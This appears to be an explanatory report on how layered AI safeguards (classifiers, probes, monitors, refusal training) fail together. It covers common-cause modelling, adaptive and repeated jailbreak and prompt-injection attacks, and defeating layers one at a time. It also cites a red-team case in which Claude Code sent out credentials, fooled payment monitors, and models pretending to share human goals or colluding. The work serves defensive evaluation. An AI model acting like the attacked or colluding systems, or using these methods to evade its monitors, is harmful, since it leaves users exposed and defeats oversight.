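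AI safeguards have some differences of this kind by design. Input and output classifiers examine different text, so their weaknesses should overlap less than those of two input classifiers. But they can still share a weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a request in Telugu written in Latin script, which neither classifier may be able to read. Littlewood and colleagues are similarly skeptical about protection systems whose channels use different sensors or physical principles. They argue that these differences make the hardware less likely to fail together, but that the programmers of both channels may still have found the same situations difficult.

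The formula also helps in choosing a replacement for a broken layer. Suppose one working layer remains, with a 1% miss rate that comes entirely from hard requests. Adding an equally good layer of the same type brings the joint miss rate to 0.5%. Adding a layer that misses 10% of all requests, regardless of difficulty, brings it to 0.1%, so the layer with the higher miss rate gives five times the protection. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that safety researchers often favor techniques that fail in unusual conditions over more reliable ones that fail when everything else does.

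Favoring difference over reliability can go too far. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who chooses a second method because it is very different from the first, but its programs are so much less reliable that two built by the first method would have been safer. In the example above, the crude layer stops being the better choice once it misses more than half of all requests. Littlewood and Miller proved that when several methods are about equally good, a system that needs only one working version does best if its designers use every method and spread the versions evenly among them. With five versions and three methods, the best split is two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

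### Shared causes as a single number

Estimating difficulty for every request is hopeless, so nuclear engineers have used a cruder method that needs only one extra number. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, describes it as the *beta-factor model*. The analyst divides a component's failure probability *Q* into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. For two components,

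P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each layer has a miss rate of 1% and β is 10%, the shared part of the joint miss rate is 0.1% and the independent part is 0.9% squared, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the product rule's 0.01%. Nearly all of it comes from shared causes, so a developer who fixed every separate weakness in both layers would only reduce the joint miss rate from 0.11% to 0.10%. This is a reason to check whether a break's cause affects one layer or several before patching it.

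A β of 10% may be too low for AI safeguards. The example in which both layers miss half of the hard requests corresponds to a β of roughly 50%.

The model is also awkward for more than two layers because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. In this example, adding layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 0.1%. The NRC says that nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced the model with a version that has more parameters, the first of which is the chance that a cause affecting two components also affects a third. If that chance is 50%, three layers with the same 1% miss rate and 10% β all fail about 0.05% of the time. For two layers, the original and extended models are identical. The handbook still describes the simple model as useful where information about common causes is scarce, as it is for AI.

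Nuclear analysts can estimate their parameters from records of past failures. The NRC's models use a related method, in which analysts count how many of those failures involved one component, two components, and so on. A developer who assigns a β to a new combination of classifiers and refusal training is mostly guessing until someone tests the layers together. The guess could be too high or too low. According to another NRC report, uncertainty in the modeling can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures enough to affect decisions.

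### The break as evidence about the next layer

The calculations so far treat the dependence between layers as fixed, either known or assumed. But a break in one layer is evidence about that dependence. Under the NRC's handbook, analysts normally enter a component's actual failure in their software as a logical fact, not just as a probability of 1.0, so that the program also updates the probability of common-cause failure in the rest of the group. If a pump fails for an unknown reason, analysts therefore rate the pump beside it as less reliable.

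For AI safeguards the same reasoning needs only a short calculation. Suppose layer 2 normally misses 2% of harmful attempts, and a researcher finds an attack that beats layer 1. The evaluator considers two possibilities:

- The layers have no relevant weakness in common, and the attack beats layer 2 with the usual probability of 2%. The evaluator gives this an 80% chance.
- The layers share a weakness, and the attack beats layer 2 with a probability of 60%. The evaluator gives this a 20% chance.

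These are the evaluator's beliefs after learning of the break but before anyone has tried the attack on layer 2. The expected conditional miss rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%

This is almost seven times the 2% the product rule would have given. Twelve of the 13.6 percentage points come from a case the evaluator thinks is unlikely. So even an evaluator who believes the layers are probably unrelated may have to plan mainly for the possibility that they are related.

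If the layer that misses 10% fails in the three-layer example from the beginning, the product rule gives a remaining risk of 5% × 2% = 0.1%. Replacing the 2% with the 13.6% result raises that risk to 0.68%. This calculation still assumes that the layer that misses 5% is independent of the other two.

Trying the attack on layer 2 can change these numbers a great deal. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies each starting belief by the probability of the observed result under that belief, then divides by the sum. If the attack also passes layer 2, the chance of a shared weakness becomes

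(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 88%

If the researcher instead prepares five variants of the attack and layer 2 stops them all, it becomes

(0.2 × 0.4⁵) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4⁵ + 0.8 × 0.98⁵) = 0.3%

| Result on layer 2 | Chance of a shared weakness | Expected conditional miss rate | Risk for the stack of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 20% | 13.6% | 0.68% |
| Stops the only attempt | 9% | 7.4% | 0.37% |
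| Stops five of five | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.11% |
| Stops four of five | 17% | 12% | 0.60% |
| Misses the only attempt | 88% | 53% | 2.7% |

In the fourth row, four successes out of five leave the evaluator's risk estimate almost where it would be with no tests, though a developer might present them as a good result. A miss is 30 times as likely if the layers share a weakness, and the four successes only just offset that evidence.

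The 0.3% figure depends on the five variants being separate tests. For an evaluator who already knows whether the layers share a weakness, one variant's result must not help to predict the next. Five rewordings of one request probably don't meet this condition. If layer 2 would treat them all alike, they amount to a single test, and the chance of a shared weakness is still 9%. Each variant must also get past layer 1 and ask for something harmful. A variant that layer 1 would have stopped provides no evidence about the conditional miss rate, even if layer 2 rejects it.

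Starting beliefs matter much more before testing than after it. An evaluator who initially put the chance of a shared weakness at 5% would expect a conditional miss rate of about 5%, while one who put it at 50% would expect 31%. After five clean tests, the first evaluator would put the chance of a shared weakness at about 0.06% and the second at about 1%. People who disagree about a break can therefore settle most of their disagreement with a few tests, provided they agree on what counts as a separate test.

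They also need to agree on how strong a shared weakness would be, and this assumption is harder to remove. A weakness that lets through 60% of variants should show up almost at once. If it let through only 20%, five clean tests would still leave an 8% chance that it existed, and it would take sixteen to bring that below 1%. Limiting the calculation to two possibilities hides this problem, because real weaknesses could let through anywhere from 2% to 60% of variants, or more.

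The 88% figure applies only to a single attempt that the researcher chose in advance. Researchers more often keep trying until something works. Suppose they got 50 separate variants past layer 1 and reported only that at least one had also passed layer 2. This result would be practically certain if the layers shared a weakness, but with so many attempts, it would happen 64% of the time even if they didn't. The evaluator's belief in a shared weakness should then rise only from 20% to 28%.

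The Fable 5 bypass got past both refusal training and classifiers. With the starting beliefs used here, that could justify anything from a slight suspicion to near certainty that the layers share a weakness, depending on how many other attempts one of the layers had stopped. Outsiders can't tell which without the technique's success rates.

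## Evidence on whether safeguards fail together

An evaluator who has to guess how likely two layers are to share a weakness can start from studies that measured how often failures coincide. Engineers measured this for ordinary software in the 1980s, and researchers have recently begun to do so for language models and their safeguards. Failures have usually coincided more often than the product rule predicts, but the size of the excess varies enormously between pairs.

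### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether programs that different people write to the same specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, a different 200 for each, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

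Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more should have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.3 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

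The total combines pairs of programs that differed widely in how often they failed together. One program failed on 323 inputs. A program from the other university failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall. Another program failed on 260 inputs, and none of the nine programs from the other university failed on any of those, though about one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently.

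The programmers seem to have made mistakes in the same parts of the problem because those parts were hard. In a questionnaire, they named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the middle point listed first. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why separately written programs fail together.

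But a shared mistake does not always cause shared failures. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles. The fault made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. So an evaluator who finds the same flaw in two AI safeguards has good reason to test them on the same attempts, but can't tell from the flaw alone how often they will fail together.

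The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. They had never claimed that using several versions was useless.

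### Whether several versions still beat one

Programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent can still be much better than one program alone. In *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, Hatton (1997) reanalyzed the Knight–Leveson data and argued that several average versions may well be better than one good version, and that their advantage would probably grow as the versions improved.

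In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated how much majority voting among three programs reduces failures. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and an average group of three failed on about 37, so voting made failures 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer.

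A stack of AI safeguards needs only one layer to catch a problem, so the closer comparison is a pair of programs that fails only when both programs fail. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. That is 54 times rarer than the failures of a single program, but 36 times more common than the product rule predicts. Adding a third program made joint failures only about 12 times rarer again. These gains are large and worth keeping, even though they are smaller than the product rule predicts. But they were measured on random inputs, and nobody was searching for inputs that defeat every program.

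Hatton's comparison is also less favorable than it sounds. Any of the six programs that never failed would have beaten the average group of three, although nobody could have identified those six from the 200 acceptance tests. In another experiment, with 20 programs running under six simulated conditions, Littlewood and colleagues found that voting made failures between 2 and 64 times rarer. The gain tended to be smaller when the programs were more reliable, the opposite of what Hatton expected. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to answer this question, and conclude that nobody can be certain diversity is worth its cost without measuring how much the programs' failures depend on each other.

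Very low failure rates are impractical to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software requires. AI safeguards face a milder version of this problem. To show with 95% confidence that two layers jointly miss no more than one attempt in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a joint miss. Human experts can't produce that many. Software can, but its attempts would provide much less evidence if they were variations on a few ideas.

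### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest in multi-version programming has revived because language models have made programs cheap to write. The approach's success now depends partly on whether different models make different mistakes. The same is true of AI safeguards, since many classifiers and monitors are language models themselves.

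Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers measured how often a pair chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose among wrong answers at random |
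|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and architectures. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A developer who buys a monitor from another company to gain independence may therefore get one very similar to the model it already has.

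The comparison with random choice probably overstates how alike the models are internally. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two unrelated models, or two unrelated people, could choose the same one. Why the models agree matters little to someone relying on the second to catch the first's mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike* takes a different approach to separating similarity from accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often they would be by chance:

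error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The rise in agreement from 82% to 90% increases the share of questions both get wrong from 1% to 5%.

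Goel and colleagues refined this measure into CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models assign to every answer as well as their top choices. A score of zero means the models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

The researchers first used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the right answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, rated a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 41%.

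Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models, grouping them by ability and measuring similarity only between models from different developers. In the more capable groups, the models' mistakes were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

The two papers imply that developers should expect a model that checks another model to miss more errors than its own accuracy suggests. If the checker works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches, then on questions like those in the Helm set, it would approve the other model's error about 60% of the time when both models are wrong. A more accurate checker would get fewer questions wrong, but its remaining errors may match those of the model it checks more often.

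These findings don't provide a joint miss rate for safety classifiers. Most classifiers only allow or block a request, so two that miss the same request necessarily make the same mistake. The tests also used exam-style questions with no attacker, and neither paper covers the models of 2026.

A more recent test suggests the pattern persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

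The last figure is more relevant to a stack that blocks a request whenever any layer flags it. But each layer in such a stack also adds its own false alarms, so a developer can't keep adding layers until one of them catches everything.

### Joint misses by classifiers, probes and monitors

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how AI safeguards fail in combination. One safeguard in these experiments is the *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text.

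Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around a small open model, including a separate guard model and two probes. They point out that researchers can mean three different things when they say that two safeguards fail together:

- An attacker can obtain the same harmful content past either safeguard, using a different prompt for each.
- Both safeguards miss the same prompt.
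- An attacker can defeat the assembled stack.

None of these can substitute for the others. Two safeguards that are each easy to defeat could still be strong together if each catches the prompts that defeat the other.

For the attacks tailored to each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much overlap to expect for reasons unrelated to the safeguards by running the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish the correlation of any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from that baseline. Among the pairs without the guard model, differences in how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful content accounted for 71% of the association.

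This result shows that most of the seven safeguards added little protection against the attack, but it is weaker evidence that effective safeguards would fail together. Five of the seven left the attack's success rate about where it was with no protection. A layer that blocks almost nothing will fail wherever the model itself fails, so its failures will look correlated with those of other layers that block almost nothing.

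Comparing the separate layers with the complete stack is more useful. Whenever the experiment was precise enough to detect a difference, the complete stack let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted. It also wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% those measurements implied. A developer who tested each layer alone would have overestimated both the stack's safety and its usefulness. However, the main model in the experiment is old and weakly protected. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because they could only measure how failures overlap if the safeguards failed fairly often. Their numbers should therefore not be applied directly to a commercial system.

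*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) provides a simpler example, from models that control robots. Four guards screened three sets of instructions. On one set, each guard flagged between 92% and 98%. On another, three guards flagged nothing and the fourth flagged 6%. The joint rate can be worked out from these separate rates. Since three guards flagged nothing, the four together caught only what the fourth caught, and about 94% of the instructions got past all of them. This second set had only 51 instructions, so a guard that flagged none of them could still have a true detection rate of up to 7%. Even so, a developer who had seen only the results on the easier set might have thought that four guards were enough.

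The clearest evidence about a specific shared cause comes from monitors that approve payments. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested twelve small models from four families. Each model checked a proposed payment against one of three sources of evidence, such as the invoice or the company's own supplier records. Every attack that reliably fooled monitors into approving a fraudulent payment came through one of these sources and fooled only the monitors that read it. Using models from different families did not protect against these attacks if the models all read the same source.

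Zanolini also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and found the same pattern, so the weakness is not limited to small or outdated models. Unlike his tests on the small models, these were not pre-registered, meaning that he had not fixed the hypotheses and criteria in advance. The findings cover only actions that a monitor can check against independent records, which may not exist when a user asks a chatbot for dangerous information.

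### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

For techniques that shape a model during training, there is hardly any measurement of this kind. Dung and Mai tried to judge the overlap by argument instead. They considered seven techniques:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* rewards answers that human raters prefer.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)* uses another AI's ratings in place of some or all of the human ones.
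- *Weak-to-strong generalization* trains a capable model under a weaker supervisor.
- *Debate* has AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
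- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own.

They then chose seven conditions that might defeat a technique. For each technique and condition, they used published research and the way the technique works to judge whether the condition would create a non-negligible chance of failure. For example, AI systems could collude to corrupt the feedback in RLAIF, where one system rates another, but not in RLHF, where people provide all the feedback.

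| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai's table marks as failing |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early to pretend that they share human goals | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
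| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training generalizes dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has all of those except collusion. A developer who used all three would still have no dependable technique under five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process that the three share. Debate and representation engineering share far fewer weaknesses. Only dangerous generalization clearly defeats both, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification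 have few weaknesses in the table, but developers are least likely to pay for them.

The table is best read as a list of hypotheses. Each entry records whether a technique could fail under a condition, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. Two techniques that share one weakness could be a riskier combination than two that share four, if that one condition is much more probable. Some entries are also debatable by Dung and Mai's own account. The table doesn't list deception or collusion as conditions under which iterated amplification could fail, but Dung and Mai write in their discussion that AI systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

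They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, and the conditions mostly concern models that develop dangerous goals, not people who misuse them. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to whether a jailbreak that defeats refusal training would also defeat an output classifier. It is more useful as a warning against counting several products of the same training process as separate layers. Goel and colleagues mention such a case. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two worked similarly.

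### Where different layers have helped

The evidence for diversity is strongest when layers look at different things. In Zanolini's experiment, one approval rule counted the sources behind the approvals instead of the monitors that approved. It was as safe as the best rule that counted monitors, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for that rule.

Even that rule did not work against every attack in the experiment. One attack made so many monitors refuse correct payments that the remaining approvals all came from a single source. Zanolini then added an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the records. It doesn't interpret language, so wording can't change its result. With this thirteenth monitor, a rule could again be both safe and usable for all the attacks he had measured. A simple check like this can do little against most misuse, but it may add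 more to a group of language models than another language model would.

The results for probes are mixed. In the robot experiment, a probe caught 12% of the instructions in the set that the four guards almost entirely missed. Adding it would have reduced the joint miss rate from about 94% to between 82% and 88%, depending on whether it caught the same instructions as the one guard that flagged any. On the set the guards handled well, the probe caught only 16%, far fewer than they did. This difference between the layers is useful, but the probe is too weak to rely on.

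In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one probe was good at distinguishing ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones but blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimized. Their guard model reduced that attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but it let through 19% of attacks of a different kind. How well a layer works, and how much it adds to the others, can therefore depend on the attack.

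Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a similar dependence among detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model reads. No method was best in every setting. Large neural detectors performed best overall, but a much simpler word-based detector was competitive on one of the difficult tests. Adding a detector that looked for structural signs of an attack produced only small gains, and only in some settings. Different inputs therefore seem to be hard for different methods, but the small gains don't suggest that combined detectors would fail nearly independently.

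Developers already use such combinations. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ combines classifiers with probes on the model's internal activity. Akinrele and Gowda say that work on such designs, which use classifiers in stages to assess the full conversation, aims to improve robustness at a lower cost. A good result for the complete system is valuable evidence about that system, but it doesn't show the probe's conditional miss rate, which determines how far to trust the probe after someone has defeated the classifier.

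### Shared causes to check after a break

Since the dependence varies so much between pairs of safeguards, an evaluator should look for specific reasons the other layers might fail along with the broken one. The studies of language models are good reason to check whether the layers share a base model, training or inputs. A probe always shares the base model with refusal training, because it reads the activity of the model it protects.

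There is less evidence about thresholds, the scores above which a classifier or monitor raises an alarm. Alotaibi and Ahmed set thresholds so that each adjustable safeguard blocked 1% of the same collection of harmless prompts, but found that this rate did not hold on other collections. A team that sets every threshold using one unrepresentative sample could make several layers too lenient at once. The same could happen if managers ask the team to reduce complaints about false alarms.

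These AI experiments mostly exclude failures of shared infrastructure. Zanolini, for instance, assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway that collects the monitors' verdicts. In a real system, a fault in that gateway could make every verdict irrelevant even if each monitor judged correctly.

| Shared cause | What to find out | Layers that a break puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Whether the layers run on one model, or on models derived from it | Refusal training, probes on that model, and any classifier or monitor built from it |
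| Same training data | Whether the layers learned from the same examples of harm, the same written rules or the same raters | Refusal training and every classifier or monitor trained on that material, even if the base models differ |
| Same input seen | Whether the layers judge the same text or check separate records | Every layer that relies on the text or record that misled the broken one; an output classifier is in less doubt if only the wording of the request caused the failure |
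| Same threshold setter | Whether one team, or one sample of harmless use, determined when each layer raises an alarm | All classifiers, probes and monitors with those thresholds, and account enforcement that depends on their alarms |
| Same infrastructure | Whether one outage, stolen credential or configuration error could disable several layers | Sandboxes, monitors, access controls and separately run classifiers that use the affected service; refusal training is usually in less doubt because it is part of the model |

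## How attackers who learn from each attempt change the calculation

A miss rate, whether for one layer or several combined, describes the attempts used to measure it. Real attackers choose their own attempts, and an *adaptive attacker* also uses the outcome of each one to design the next, so the share of attempts that succeed can rise even though the layers haven't changed.

Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show how much a model's measured resistance depends on the attacker. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, could not find a successful attack on its latest models. The two companies then trained a stronger attacker against older models. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, this attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 at least once in 57.5% of them. Opus 4.8 had also resisted nearly every attack in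 an earlier test of web browsing. Professional testers then developed new attacks against its predecessor, and at least one of those attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 62.8% of 129 test environments. Both results measure the model alone, because Anthropic had switched off its additional safeguards. A developer who stopped at the easier tests would have reported a miss rate near zero, which would have been accurate for those attacks.

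Attackers also choose how to deliver their instructions. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Its trained defenses depend on working out what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. A low miss rate for instructions hidden in documents therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can get a user to enter the instructions directly.

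### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 50% chance in 700. A layer that stops 99.9% of attempts may therefore stop far fewer than 99.9% of attackers.

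Anthropic's engineering post reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly 0.1% on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 "adaptive" attempts. The second figure is oddly lower than the 9.5% expected from attackers who merely repeat themselves, since attackers who learn should do better.

The choice of attacks partly explains this. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan selected attacks from an existing pool that had worked on several models. The people who created them had adapted them to earlier models, so the 100 attempts measure the effect of trying repeatedly more than the effect of learning from each attempt.

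The remaining difference is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The benchmark has 19 scenarios. If 18 were impossible to break and attacks on the other succeeded 1.9% of the time, the average success rate would be 0.1% for one attempt and about 4.5% for 100. Repeating an attack helps only where it has some chance of working. The same unequal difficulty that makes layers fail together therefore makes repeated attempts less successful than the formula predicts.

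Other published results follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. In July 2026 Anthropic published results from a newer benchmark that allows 15 attempts. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the rate for a single attempt.

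| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The tests used different attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank all four models. An attacker who learns could also exceed the figures in the last column. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every ten failures. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 42%, compared with 9.5% if the chance stays at 0.1%.

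A layer can also look less effective when the attacker can try repeatedly. In the coding test, Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% of attempts, a cut of about 70%. But the share of scenarios the attacker could break within 200 attempts fell only from 57.5% to 37.5%, a cut of about a third. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its graphical interface, the safeguards reduced success on single attempts from 7.14% to 5.11% and made no statistically significant difference after 200. That test had only 14 scenarios, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, developers should publish both single-attempt and repeated-attempt results, because single-attempt results alone can make safeguards look much more effective than they would be against a persistent attacker.

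### Beating the layers separately or all at once

The formula for repeated attempts treats the stack as a single obstacle. An attacker may do better by working on the layers one at a time.

Suppose a system has three independent layers, and one try in 1,000 gets past each. If a single try has to beat all three, the attacker needs an average of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 tries, or a billion. If the attacker can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions, about 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 tries are enough. At one try per second, the first attack takes about 32 years and the second takes 50 minutes. A fourth layer would multiply the tries needed for the first attack by 1,000, but it would add only 1,000 tries to the second.

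A combination lock works the same way. A thief who can feel each dial click into place needs very few turns, but one who learns only whether the lock has opened must try whole combinations.

The lower figure applies when the attacker can tell whether an attempt got past a particular layer, either because the system reveals which layer blocked it or because the attacker has a copy of that layer to practice on. It also requires that the solutions to the separate layers work together, and that each keeps working until the attacker finds the others. The figure of a billion applies when the attacker has nothing to practice on and learns only that the whole attempt failed.

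The solutions don't have to combine perfectly. If a set of three worked together only 10% of the time, an attacker who started again after each failure would need about 30,000 tries, still nowhere near a billion. It matters more how many layers the attacker can work on separately:

| Layers the attacker can solve separately | Average tries needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 billion |
| One | about 1 million |
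| Two | about 3,000 |
| Three | about 3,000 |

The last two rows are the same because an attacker who has solved two layers can use the full stack to test the third. Any attempt that still fails must have been stopped by the third layer. A developer who hides the workings of just one layer therefore gains very little if attackers can study the other two.

A published break gives every attacker the solution to one of the three layers. If attackers have to beat all the layers at once, this reduces the work from a billion tries to a million. If they can solve the layers separately, it reduces the work from 3,000 tries to 2,000. The proportional loss is much greater in the first case, but the remaining layers still take 500 times as many tries to defeat as in the second. An evaluator who knows only that a break removed "one layer of three" can't tell which case applies.

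There is some experimental evidence that an attacker's ability to learn from each attempt matters. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, found that attacking an open-source stack one component at a time raised the success rate from 0% to 71%, or to 33% when the attacker had no access to the target. The 0% came from conventional attacks not designed for a layered system, so it is weak evidence of how an attacker who knew about the layers would do.

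The 71% figure should not be applied to a commercial product. McKenzie and colleagues built the stack from small open models, with only input and output filters around a model trained to refuse harmful requests. It had no account enforcement, so failed attempts had no consequences for the attacker. They also assumed that the attacker knew which component had blocked each attempt. The test favored the defense in one respect, because the researchers let the filters wrongly block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be practical in a real service.

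McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers avoid revealing which component blocked a request and keep their filter models separate from publicly available ones. Both make it harder for attackers to defeat the layers one at a time. These measures are probably worth taking, but the 33% result suggests that attackers can make considerable progress without access to the target system.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

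If a capable attacker can easily get through weak layers, a developer might do better to put the same effort into one very good layer. Oscar Delaney argues this in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025), a forum post published under the name OscarD. He says an intelligent adversary may be able to get past every layer below some level of robustness, however many there are. His example is a state-level hacker who knows of unpatched software flaws. No number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would keep that hacker out.

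A hypothetical example shows how an expert attacker can reverse the ranking of two designs. One developer has five independent layers that each miss 20% of ordinary attempts, and another has a single layer that misses 1%. Together, the five layers miss 0.03% of ordinary attempts, about 30 times fewer than the single layer. Now suppose an expert gets past each of the five layers 95% of the time and past the single layer 5% of the time. Even if the five layers fail independently for that expert, the expert gets past all of them 77% of the time, so tests on ordinary users would have favored the wrong design.

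Delaney adds that more layers make a system harder to reason about and give attackers more interactions to exploit. His argument applies best when the adversary is a formidable state or an AI system more capable than any human, and he expects these to be the adversaries that matter most in AI safety. To show that such an AI system is safe, he would prefer one strong argument that people can check step by step to many weaker ones. He concedes that strong arguments are hard to find and that any of them could contain an unnoticed flaw.

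Two of the replies disagree about what defense in depth means. Chris Leong compares weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank, and thinks it would be odd to use the term when a few layers provide most of the protection. Another commenter, zeshen, says that safety engineers don't treat the idea as a choice between many poor barriers and one good one. Even an excellent barrier can fail, so there should be a second, but that is no reason to weaken the first. Delaney answers that resources are limited and someone has to decide how to divide them.

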